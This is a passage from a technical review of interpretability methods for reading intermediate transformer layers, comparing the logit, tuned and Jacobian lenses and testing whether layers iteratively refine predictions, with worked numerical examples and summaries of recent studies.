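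To check this without a lens, they ran the model on a sentiment question and saved the hidden state at one layer, at the last position before the answer. They then ran the model on an MMLU question, replaced the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers.

Pythia still answered with a letter when its state in an early layer was replaced, because enough layers remained to read the multiple-choice question from the other tokens and find the valid options. Replacing the state in a late layer made the model answer "positive" or "negative" to a question that offered only letters. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

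The two methods also agreed for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but not for Llama 3 8B. In that model, the lens put the transition too late because words such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of its predictions.

The experiment supports the claim that the model determines what kind of answer to give partway through its layers. It doesn't test whether the model chooses between the options later, because it counts A, B, C and D as the same outcome. Copying states between MMLU questions with different correct letters would test that.

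### Does the model guess, or does the lens?

The common words predicted from early layers are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues argue that relying on word frequencies is the best strategy for a layer with little context, and that training a language model naturally produces this strategy. But only the tuned lens's training requires a prediction from an early layer.

Consider what that training does when a hidden state carries no usable information about the next token. The lens can then only give the same probabilities q for every context. Write p_x for the model's final prediction in context x, and m for the average of all these predictions. The average KL divergence that the lens tries to minimise is

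average over x of Σ p_x(v) log p_x(v) - Σ m(v) log q(v)

where the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. The lens can't affect the first term. What remains is the cross-entropy between m and q, which is smallest when q equals m. The best lens for an uninformative state therefore outputs the model's average prediction, and common words come first in it.

Suppose there are four equally common contexts. In each, the model's final output gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and a noun 0.6, with a different noun each time. Averaged over the four contexts, the probability is 0.4 for "the" and 0.15 for each noun. The lens with the lowest loss would rank "the" first in every context, although the model never does. Someone reading the sequence would see an early prediction of "the" that later layers always replace with a noun, even if the early layers had made no prediction.

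The argument also applies to states with a little information. If the lens can extract only the fact that the last token was "of", its best output is the average prediction over all contexts that end in "of".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the lens's bias (the constant vector it adds), its readings became nearly identical to those of the logit lens, which were noise at those layers. All of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output there came from adding a constant, and they conclude that the lens was ignoring the input.

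In that model's early layers, the raw state still enters the tuned lens's formula alongside the constant, but the improvement over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input. The tuned lens therefore didn't recover information about the particular sentence that the logit lens missed. A more complex head might still find such information in the early states.

Gupta and colleagues had already tried to rule out a bias in the lens. They first argued, in general terms, that the same loss trains the lens at every layer, so an artefact of the loss should appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only in the early ones. But averaging would also produce this pattern, because later states contain more information and the lens therefore averages less.

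Next, they compared the average probability of each token at early layers with its average at the output. The two matched closely for the tuned lens, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability. So the tuned lens doesn't give common words too much probability overall. The comparison can't show whether the early state is informative, because a lens that always output the average would match perfectly. In the example with four contexts, "the" has an average probability of 0.4 both early on and at the output, but it is the top word in all four contexts early on and in none at the output.

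Their third test was to retrain the lens for Pythia with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This is good evidence that "the" does not appear there merely because it accounts for so many of the training updates.

They describe the test as masking the token's contribution to the loss, and how well it rebuts the averaging argument depends on how they did this. If they reduced the term for "the" in every context, the best constant guess in the example would give "the" less than 0.1%, so its continued appearance in the real lens would be evidence against a purely constant guess. If they instead skipped most of the contexts where "the" was the outcome, "the" could remain a likely second choice in all the others, and the average could still rank it first.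 In both cases, the other common words kept their full weight. Because the lens has far fewer adjustable coordinates than there are tokens, a constant that favours common words as a group may have raised "the" as well.

A constant guess can't fully explain the readings in Pythia. The top token at the first layer varies from one passage to another, and about a fifth of the common-word guesses remain the top prediction at the output. No single word guessed every time could do this well, since even "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text. The lens must be using something in the input, though perhaps little more than the last token.

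So the results for Pythia and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may both be right, since they come from different models and different lenses, and nobody has yet reported the same tests on both. A useful next step would be to remove the bias from the lenses for Pythia and the Llama models, and to compare their early readings with predictions made from the last token alone. Until then, the common words at early layers are best read as a sign of how little a linear map can extract from those layers. They are not good evidence that the model first predicts "the" and later revises that prediction. Gupta and colleagues found mostly rare tokens at the same layers when they used the logit lens, so the words that appear also depend on the lens.

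### Three geometric phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied the matrix of the tuned lens at each layer rather than the predicted words. This matrix shows which directions in the hidden state the lens has to correct most. If neighbouring layers need corrections along the same directions, the model is probably storing predictive information in a similar form at both.

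They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared the strongest directions and gave the similarity a score from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same). In every model, the score rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell towards the end. They divided the layers accordingly:

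| Phase | Average share of layers | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | The model adds a set of candidate tokens |
| Middle | 59% | One candidate gains on the others |
| Last | 21% | The model writes the winner in a form its output head can read |

Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the other two phases grew little. In Qwen models, the middle phase grew by about 0.9 layers for each extra layer. If the middle phase is correctly interpreted as choosing between candidates, deeper models use most of their additional layers for that.

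The accuracy results fit this account. During the middle phase, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final choice at up to about 56% of positions, compared with only 3% to 10% for the logit lens. The logit lens improved to between 30% and 50% in the last phase, when the updates to the hidden state also became much larger. A linear map could therefore recover much of the answer well before the model's own head could.

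The boundaries are less certain than they appear in the table. The method finds one transition in each half of the model, so it will divide any profile with a single broad hump into three parts. Lombardo and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational. They didn't change hidden states to test, for instance, whether the middle layers choose between candidates.

The finding about the bias in Claude raises a question about the first phase. Lombardo and colleagues set the bias aside because it shifts every state by the same amount, and they compare only the directions of the corrections, not their sizes. If the matrix does almost nothing in the early layers of the models they studied too, its strongest directions there could be mostly noise, and neighbouring layers would look dissimilar for that reason alone. The score would then rise where the matrix starts to matter, which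 may not be where the model finishes gathering candidates.

There is some evidence against this. In the two models with 32 billion parameters, the lens's top token at the first layer matched the final choice about 20% of the time, too often for a fixed guess. Measuring how much of that accuracy remains without the matrix would help settle the question.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Prediction depth suggests that networks use more of their layers on hard examples. Studies disagree about whether language models do this. Curth and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 that found little sign of it. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the second half of the layers contributed much less to the residual stream than the first, and saw no evidence that later layers combined intermediate results in multi-step problems. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no systematic difference in depth use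 between easy and hard tasks.

Those studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and a long answer contains many easy tokens however hard the problem is. Curth and colleagues instead used the family puzzles described earlier, which have one-word answers. They controlled the difficulty by varying the number of relationships in the story from 2 to 10, with 100 stories at each level.

In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. Some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, reached plausible answers several layers earlier on the easy stories. In the causal tests, information about a relationship generally began to spread to other tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer. It also reached the end of the sentence earlier on average, although this second result did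 not hold in a version with more varied relationships.

Further training made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 puzzles using two methods. One method adjusted only the attention parts, through a small number of added parameters, and the other adjusted every weight. After either kind of training, the models could solve new stories of the same lengths as those in the training set.

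After the lighter training, the logit lens showed answers forming at about the same depth for every story length. But the causal tests showed that the models spread information over more layers in longer stories. The lens did not reveal this because it shows only when the answer becomes readable at the last token, and much of the extra computation took place at earlier tokens.

When training could change all the weights, the models used much more of their depth on the puzzles, and harder stories took more layers to solve, even when read through the lens. But these models lost their general ability to write text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relationships, which the lightly trained models could still solve. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to use all its layers on the stories it has seen may have no layers left for longer ones.

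## Is each layer a step of refinement?

A common way to explain a sequence of predictions is that each layer takes the prediction from the layer before and makes it a little better. The "guess-then-refine" account in the previous section is one version of this refinement view. The view combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- **Improvement:** if the same head reads every layer, the loss falls with depth.
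- **A common target:** all the layers estimate the same quantity, so their states differ in accuracy but not in subject.
- **A similar operation:** the layers all do much the same thing to the state, so one layer applied repeatedly could replace several.

Gradient descent, the procedure behind most network training, satisfies all three. To minimize f(x) = x²/2 from a starting point of x = 1, it repeatedly subtracts the slope, which here equals x, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.5, x goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and f falls from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031. Every step applies the same rule to the same variable and brings it closer to the minimum at zero. In the XOR network from the first section, by contrast, the two layers compute different things, and the first doesn't lower the loss.

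### Where the view came from

Veit and colleagues found that removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and that shuffling the layers of a 110-layer one raised the error only gradually. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, removing any layer raised the error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance for ten classes. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out that the results for residual networks are hard to reconcile with what researchers used to assume, that each layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract description of the input. If each layer needed a completely new description from the layer before, removing or shuffling layers should have raised the error sharply.

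Greff and colleagues proposed that successive layers refine the same features. Image networks consist of several stages, each a run of residual blocks whose states have the same size. In their account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature, the other blocks improve it, and the level of abstraction changes only between stages. Formally, if a feature has the value a_k after block k and converges towards A, then the average of a_k - A over many inputs should be zero for every k.

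In a test on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the estimates were too low on average.

This is a weak test because the true value of A is unknown. Substituting the stage's final output for it makes the spread shrink even when the blocks estimate nothing. Suppose three blocks each add an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard deviation of the difference from the final value is 1.73 before the first block, 1.41 after it, 1 after the second and 0 after the third.

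Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more precise argument. Let L(h) be the loss when the final classifier reads the state h. If a layer adds a small vector F, then to first order

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a layer lowers the loss when its added vector is at more than 90 degrees to the gradient, which makes their dot product negative. Applying the formula to each layer in turn shows that the final loss is roughly the loss at layer l plus the sum of these dot products over all later layers. Training lowers the final loss, so it encourages negative dot products. Because L(h_l) is the loss of a prediction read through the final head, the argument applies directly to the logit lens.

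However, training only has to make the sum negative. One layer can raise the loss or leave it unchanged if later layers compensate. The product is exactly zero for the first layer of the XOR network, yet the network needs that layer.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between the vector each block adds and the gradient in four residual architectures on CIFAR-10. On average, the added vector pointed against the gradient at every block, most strongly in the higher ones. When they applied the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually. The last few blocks mainly corrected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the label.

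The early blocks fitted the refinement view less well. In two of the architectures, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing them ruined the network's accuracy. The first-order formula doesn't apply to changes that large. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them. They also tried making blocks share the same weights, which should work if the blocks perform similar operations. Naive sharing gave poor results, though simple fixes helped.

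### Removing, swapping and repairing layers

Language models also tolerate considerable changes to their layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept between 72% and 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The first layer was an exception, because deleting it made the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers also broke the Pythia models, but not GPT-2.

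The refinement view predicts roughly this, since skipping one step of gradient descent makes the result slightly less accurate and swapping two identical steps changes nothing. But there are other explanations. Swapping two layers also does no harm if they write unrelated information into the residual stream, and removing a layer does little harm if that layer does very little. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections make a network behave like a collection of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. They suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

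*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), mentioned in the previous section, fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, for example those halfway through each model. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end. This fits both refinement in smaller steps and a fixed series of different stages that each take more layers.

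Networks can also partly compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction in a 12-layer language model. The logit of the predicted word fell by only 42% to 50% of what those components had contributed, and he attributes the difference to the remaining components computing something different after the removal. Some of the difference may simply come from the final normalisation, which, as Oskin notes, scales up all the logits when removing components shrinks the state.

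Refinement would produce self-repair, because each step responds to whatever error is present. If someone moves x from 0.25 back to 1, gradient descent brings it down again. But a backup component that becomes active only when another one fails would also produce self-repair, so self-repair doesn't show that the layers normally do the same job.

### Stages of inference

Lad and colleagues used these results and several other measurements to divide language models into four stages:

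| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the last few tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties of the text | Probes become more accurate, but logit-lens predictions hardly approach the final one |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidate next tokens | Units that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through |
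| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it, and the feed-forward blocks add their largest vectors |

The second stage counts against the improvement claim, at least when the layers are read with the model's own head, as Lad and colleagues did using the logit lens. But a lack of progress through that lens can mean that the layer stores the information in different coordinates. Lombardo and colleagues got much better readings from the middle layers of other models with a tuned lens, which suggests that some of the apparent lack of progress comes from the logit lens.

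Evidence from attention and from the types of units suggests that layers at different depths do different things, and this evidence doesn't depend on reading intermediate predictions. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that an average over many tokens can hide how the model handles a particular kind of token.

A transformer trained on a regression task can combine preparation with refinement. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) reports that the model's predictions become more accurate with depth, and that a simple formula with two adjustable numbers per layer reproduces what the layers do. Most of the layers also make the problem easier by lowering its condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature. A high condition number slows gradient descent. The median fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, while the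 solution stayed the same.

Suppose the step size is 1.5 divided by the steepest curvature. With a condition number of 3,000, each step of gradient descent reduces the error in the shallowest direction by only 0.05%, so halving it takes about 1,400 steps. With a condition number of 10, halving it takes between four and five steps. A layer that lowers the condition number can be very useful even if it doesn't improve the current prediction. The layers in this network perform a similar operation, but they change the problem as well as the estimate of its answer.

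### Models for tables

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) ran similar tests on six tabular foundation models. These are transformers that receive a table with labels for some of its rows and predict the other labels without further training. Such a model has the same task from start to finish, so it is a more natural candidate for refinement than a language model.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model's decoder for each layer. Across 49 two-class datasets, these decoders performed well even in the early layers, where they did much better than the original decoder. Performance rose abruptly at first, then kept improving slowly in some models. Probes fitted at one layer also worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, as expected if later layers keep existing information and add to it.

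Skipping an early layer hurt performance the most, while skipping a middle or late one made little difference. To find out why, Balef and colleagues tracked the predictions through the layers that followed each skipped one. Performance often dropped at first and then recovered over the next few layers, unless the first layer was skipped. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models. These results support the idea that the middle and later layers refine the prediction.

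However, the models were generally sensitive to swapping layers, more so than language models are. If the layers all did the same thing, their order shouldn't matter. Balef and colleagues also found a version of the four stages, in which the first stage maps the encoded table into a form that later layers can use. Two models that process the table more thoroughly beforehand depended less on their first layers.

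They then trained a small model that applies a single layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, while one layer applied only once did clearly worse. So this task doesn't require six different operations. A model with six separate layers may still perform different operations in each, as the larger models' sensitivity to swapping layers suggests. The experiment was small, and neither version matched the best tabular models.

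### Layers that reverse the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in many language models, each layer partly removes what the previous layer added to the residual stream. If layers refine one another's work, one might instead expect each to add to what the previous layer contributed. They took the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and -1 for opposite ones.

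In five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average for neighbouring layers was typically between -0.15 and -0.3, and in places as low as -0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart mostly wrote at right angles or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern, possibly because they use dropout.

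The models learn this behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger. Each layer is also responding directly to the previous one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled what one layer had added, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, less strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, which may be another case of self-repair.

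A cosine of -0.2 is a modest reversal overall. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. But the effect varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small change in its input along the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output. The responses clustered around -1, which cancels the change completely, and around +0.5, which amplifies it by half.

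They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use context to remove the wrong ones. They have not tested this directly. In its favour, the effect is stronger on tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings, such as numbers and punctuation, and becomes more frequent later in a text.

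This doesn't refute the refinement view, because gradient descent can also reverse direction. With a step size of 1.5, x goes from 1 to -0.5 to 0.25. Each step is in the opposite direction to the last, but f falls from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031, just as fast as with a step size of 0.5.

With two coordinates, the reversal can be partial, as it is in the language models. Let f(x, y) = (x² + 0.2y²)/2, and start at (1, 3.5) with the same step size of 1.5:

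| | x | y | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| After one step | -0.5 | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| After two steps | 0.25 | 1.72 | 0.33 |

The second step goes in the opposite direction from the first along x and in the same direction along y. The loss falls at both steps, and the cosine between them is -0.18, within the range Patrawala and colleagues found.

The details of the response are harder to interpret. A layer would respond with -1 if it replaced a rough estimate with a better one, because it would remove any earlier error, but also if it overwrote old information with something unrelated. The amplified directions don't fit the simplest picture of refinement, because gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function never increases a deviation. To decide whether each layer is a step of refinement, one would have to measure whether the reversals lower the loss.

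The reversals matter in either case to anyone reading predictions layer by layer. Someone who recorded only the sign of x in the first example would see positive, negative, positive, even though x is getting steadily closer to zero. Similarly, a word that appears at layer 12 of a language model may come from something that layer 13 removes.

### Reading what a layer adds

Most of the methods so far read the state that a layer leaves behind. One can also read only what the layer adds, because the final logit of a word is a sum of contributions from all the layers once they are scaled by the same final normalisation. Oskin breaks this sum down further, into 46,080 components in his main 12-layer model. Each component multiplies a fixed vector c by an activation a that depends on the input. If w is the direction that the final head reads for the predicted word, the component's contribution is

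a(c · w)

Components can make positive or negative contributions to a logit, and the number needed to account for it depends heavily on how one treats the signs. Suppose two components contribute +3 and +2, a hundred others contribute +0.1 each, and another hundred contribute -0.1 each. The small contributions cancel, so the total is 5, and the two largest components account for all of it. If one ignores the signs, the contributions add up to 25, and it takes 177 components to reach 90% of that.

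Real models have much more cancellation. In Oskin's main model, the contributions against the predicted word added up to a median of 20 times the net total, and across 18 models the median was 7 times. Typically, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net logit when counting with signs, compared with 23,971 when counting absolute values. Keeping about eight well-chosen components at the position being predicted, and setting all the others there to zero, usually produced the same word. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions.

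*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to find which layers produce the answer. Almost all of it came from the last few feed-forward blocks, and about a third from the final one. The vectors these blocks add are about 55 degrees from the direction the head reads, but their sum points along it. For example, two vectors of length 1, 55 degrees to either side of that direction, each have a component of 0.57 along it and 0.82 across it. When they are added, the components across it cancel, leaving 1.15 along it.

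In this model, the answer does not build up evenly through the layers, at least in the form that the final head can read. The earlier layers may still contribute indirectly, but signed accounting credits a component only for what it writes directly to the output. Oskin found signs that this undercounts the earlier layers in his own model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the 16 highest-scoring from the earlier half changed 29%.

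To find out what the rest of the model is doing, he also fitted a single matrix for each layer that predicts the layer's output state from its input state, and tested it on new text. The matrix accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds in the main model, and 79% in a second small model. These percentages measure length. Using squared length, the more usual measure of explained variation, 74% becomes about 55%.

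Oskin regards this linear part as upkeep that carries information forward and keeps it organised, whatever word is being predicted. But a fixed linear map can also perform refinement on its own. For example, gradient descent on x²/2 with a step size of 1.5 multiplies x by -0.5 each time, so a linear map describes every step exactly.

In another test, he replaced a layer's output at one position with the map's prediction, and the model still chose the same word in a median of 92% of cases. Models often keep their prediction even when a layer is missing, so this result would be more informative if compared with deleting the layer at that position.

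### Networks that repeat the same block

Looped networks are the most favourable case for the refinement view because they apply the same block of layers several times, and the same head can read the state after each loop. This leaves open whether the predictions improve from loop to loop and whether every loop works on the same quantity.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped language models. In three of them, Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, the state after each layer approached a fixed point, becoming nearly the same from one loop to the next. The state still differed between layers, so these models kept cycling through the same series of states, and the changes during each loop cancelled out. In the fourth model, Ouro, the states kept drifting.

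Within each loop, the layers went through stages much like those of an ordinary language model. Probes that answered multiple-choice questions from the hidden states did best in the middle of the block, while the logit lens became more accurate towards the end of the block. In the later loops of Ouro, the lens's accuracy fell at first and then rose. Ouro has no separate output layers after the loop, and the early layers of each new loop apparently move the state out of the form that the output head can decode.

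A reading taken after every layer would therefore show Ouro's predictions getting worse and then better in each loop. Readings at the end of each loop are easier to compare, because the state has just been through the same layers each time. In Huginn, the information that probes could extract improved for about ten loops and then levelled off. If these models refine anything, it is more natural to treat each loop as a step of refinement than each layer.

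Repeating the block more often than in training does not always help. Blayney and colleagues varied how much of the old state small Parcae models carry into the next loop. They trained the models with up to 16 loops and then ran them for up to 128. The stages and perplexity remained stable in the model that carried over a quarter of the state. In the model that carried over all of it, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and perplexity rose once the model ran more loops than in training.

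In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) gave looped transformers tasks with known intermediate steps. In one task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to follow the relations in order through a network of facts. Training rewarded only the final answer. The researchers compared two designs, each with three layers in its loop.

In the first design, which receives the original input again in every loop, a single position holds the current entity. The logit lens identified this entity with 100% accuracy after every loop, even on inputs longer than those in training. Causal tests showed that the model uses this state. When the researchers replaced it with the state from another example, the model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity.

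In the second design, which receives the input only once, each intermediate entity became readable at the position of the relation that leads to it. Replacing the state at one of these positions also changed the later entities, and the final answer changed accordingly in 73% of cases.

These networks perform the same operation in every loop, but each loop works out a new entity from the previous one rather than refining a single prediction. The readings from the first design usually wouldn't match the final answer until the end of the computation, although each one correctly shows the current step.

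On other tasks, the models could get the right answer without readable intermediate steps. One task starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, the models solved problems longer than those in training, but the logit lens recovered many intermediate numbers only weakly. With a modulus of 11, the first design also succeeded, and far more steps were readable.

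A likely reason is that the right answer doesn't always depend on the exact intermediate number. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the next step is to multiply by 10 and add 1. Both 3 and 8 then lead to 31, since 10 × 3 + 1 = 31 and 10 × 8 + 1 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. A model can treat 3 and 8 as the same number here and still get the right answer. With a modulus of 11, which is prime, different numbers always lead to different results unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11, so the model has to distinguish them.

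A readable representation may still be useless to the next step. In the second design, Liang and colleagues took an entity's representation either just after the model had computed it or after further loops. The lens could still read the older representation in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the correct next entity was 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the fresh one. Adding a particular vector to the older representation raised the score to 0.70, and subtracting it from the fresh one lowered the score to 0.03. The vector evidently changes whether the model can use the entity, even though the lens can read it either way.

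Both designs eventually failed on longer chains. An error at one step usually carried over to the next, whereas gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 halves any error at each step. If each step has a 3% chance of going wrong and the model never recovers, it will complete a chain of 30 steps correctly only about 40% of the time.

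## Forecasting the answer and showing the steps towards it

When Liang and colleagues' looped models followed a chain of facts, the correct reading partway through was usually an entity that the model would never output. A lens that gave the final answer after every loop would have forecast the output better but hidden the steps. Researchers measure forecasting by comparing a layer's reading with the model's final output. To measure how well a lens shows the steps, they need problems with a known intermediate concept, so they can check whether the reading contains it.

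The tuned lens is trained only to forecast the model's final prediction. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It reads a hidden state through the average effect that such a state has on the model's output at the current and later tokens.

### How the Jacobian lens works

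A small change to one coordinate of the hidden state h_l at token t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the matrix of the ratios of effect to change, with a row for each coordinate of the final state and a column for each coordinate of h_l.

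Because the later layers are nonlinear, the Jacobian differs from one text to another. A direction that stands for "Mars" might raise the score of "red" in a question about colours and the score of "rover" in an article about space. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency to make the model say a word, without the particular use that one sentence makes of it, so they took an average:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(l, t)

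The average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, over every position t in them, and over every position t' from t onwards. The reading is then

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The matrix J_l stands in for all the layers after l. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves h_l unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Calculating J_l requires only the slopes that standard software already computes for training, whereas the tuned lens's matrix needs a target to match. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

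The XOR network from the first section shows what the averaging does. After layer 1, the state is (a, b, ab, 0), and layer 2 computes the score s = 8(a + b - 2ab - 0.5). The slopes of s with respect to a, b and ab are 8, 8 and -16 for every input, so the Jacobian lens reads 8a + 8b - 16ab. At the input, the slopes vary. With respect to either bit, the slope is 8 in three of the four cases and -8 for (1, 1), which averages to 4. (This takes the slope of ReLU at exactly zero to be zero, as most software does.)

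| a, b | Logit lens after layer 1 | Jacobian lens at the input | Jacobian lens after layer 1 | Network's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | -4 |

After layer 1, the Jacobian lens separates the cases correctly, whereas the logit lens gives zero for all of them. The Jacobian lens's scores are each too high by 4, because slopes contain no information about constants. At the input, it fails badly and gives its highest score to (1, 1), where the right answer is 0, because averaging the slope hides its change of sign. Early layers of a language model have the most nonlinear computation still ahead of them, so one would expect this kind of failure there.

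### Why it differs from a fitted lens

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout of a model's future outputs. The link is a version of Stein's lemma. If a variable is normally distributed, the average slope of a function of it equals the slope of the straight line that best fits the function. For f(x) = x³ and a standard normal x, both slopes are 3. For other distributions, the two slopes can differ. If x is always 1 or -1, then x³ = x and the best line has a slope of 1, but the average slope of f is still 3.

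A fitted lens can also use correlations unrelated to the effect of the state it reads. Suppose the answer depends only on a number w stored at an earlier token, which a later layer will fetch. At the last token, a coordinate u has the same variance as w and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The best linear forecast of the answer from u has a slope of 0.8, but the Jacobian is zero because changing u does not change the answer. The fitted lens would therefore forecast the answer better, although the Jacobian lens would describe more accurately what u does.

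### Mars and red

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt whose answer is "red", which the model reaches through an unstated intermediate step, Mars. They numbered the layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens produced "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onwards.

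The tuned lens's reading is an excellent forecast, since it gives the right word with more than 60% of the layers still to come. But it is a misleading account of the computation, because someone who saw only this sequence of readings would conclude that the model had its answer by layer 38 and did little afterwards.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects early on what kind of word is coming and then outputs the likeliest word of that kind. The "color" that the Jacobian lens finds in the early part of the sequence fits this explanation. If it is right, "red" at layer 38 may be correct partly by chance. A matching prompt about Neptune would help to test this. If the tuned lens still began with "red", it would be predicting a typical colour without having identified the planet. The state did contain more than "red", since "Mars" appeared lower in the tuned lens's ranking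 at some layers.

Other examples follow the same pattern. When the model was asked to work out 3² - 2 silently while copying a sentence, both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave "nine" and then "seven" from its states. The Jacobian lens also gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers. On the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens gave the next letter, while the logit lens gave mostly noise.

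*J-Space* (2026), a small replication on an open model, tested Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it as the top concept at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used a single prompt, but anyone can repeat it.

### Comparing the lenses on known steps

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts covering two-step facts, associations, questions in other languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each prompt had at least one known intermediate concept, a single-token word that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the model's output. They read each prompt at one chosen token and counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k words at any layer. They combined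 the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen tokens are followed by a full stop or a line break, so an accurate forecast of the next token contains no information about the subject.

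The ranking reverses for forecasting the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was closest to that prediction at every depth. The Jacobian lens was furthest from it through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token.

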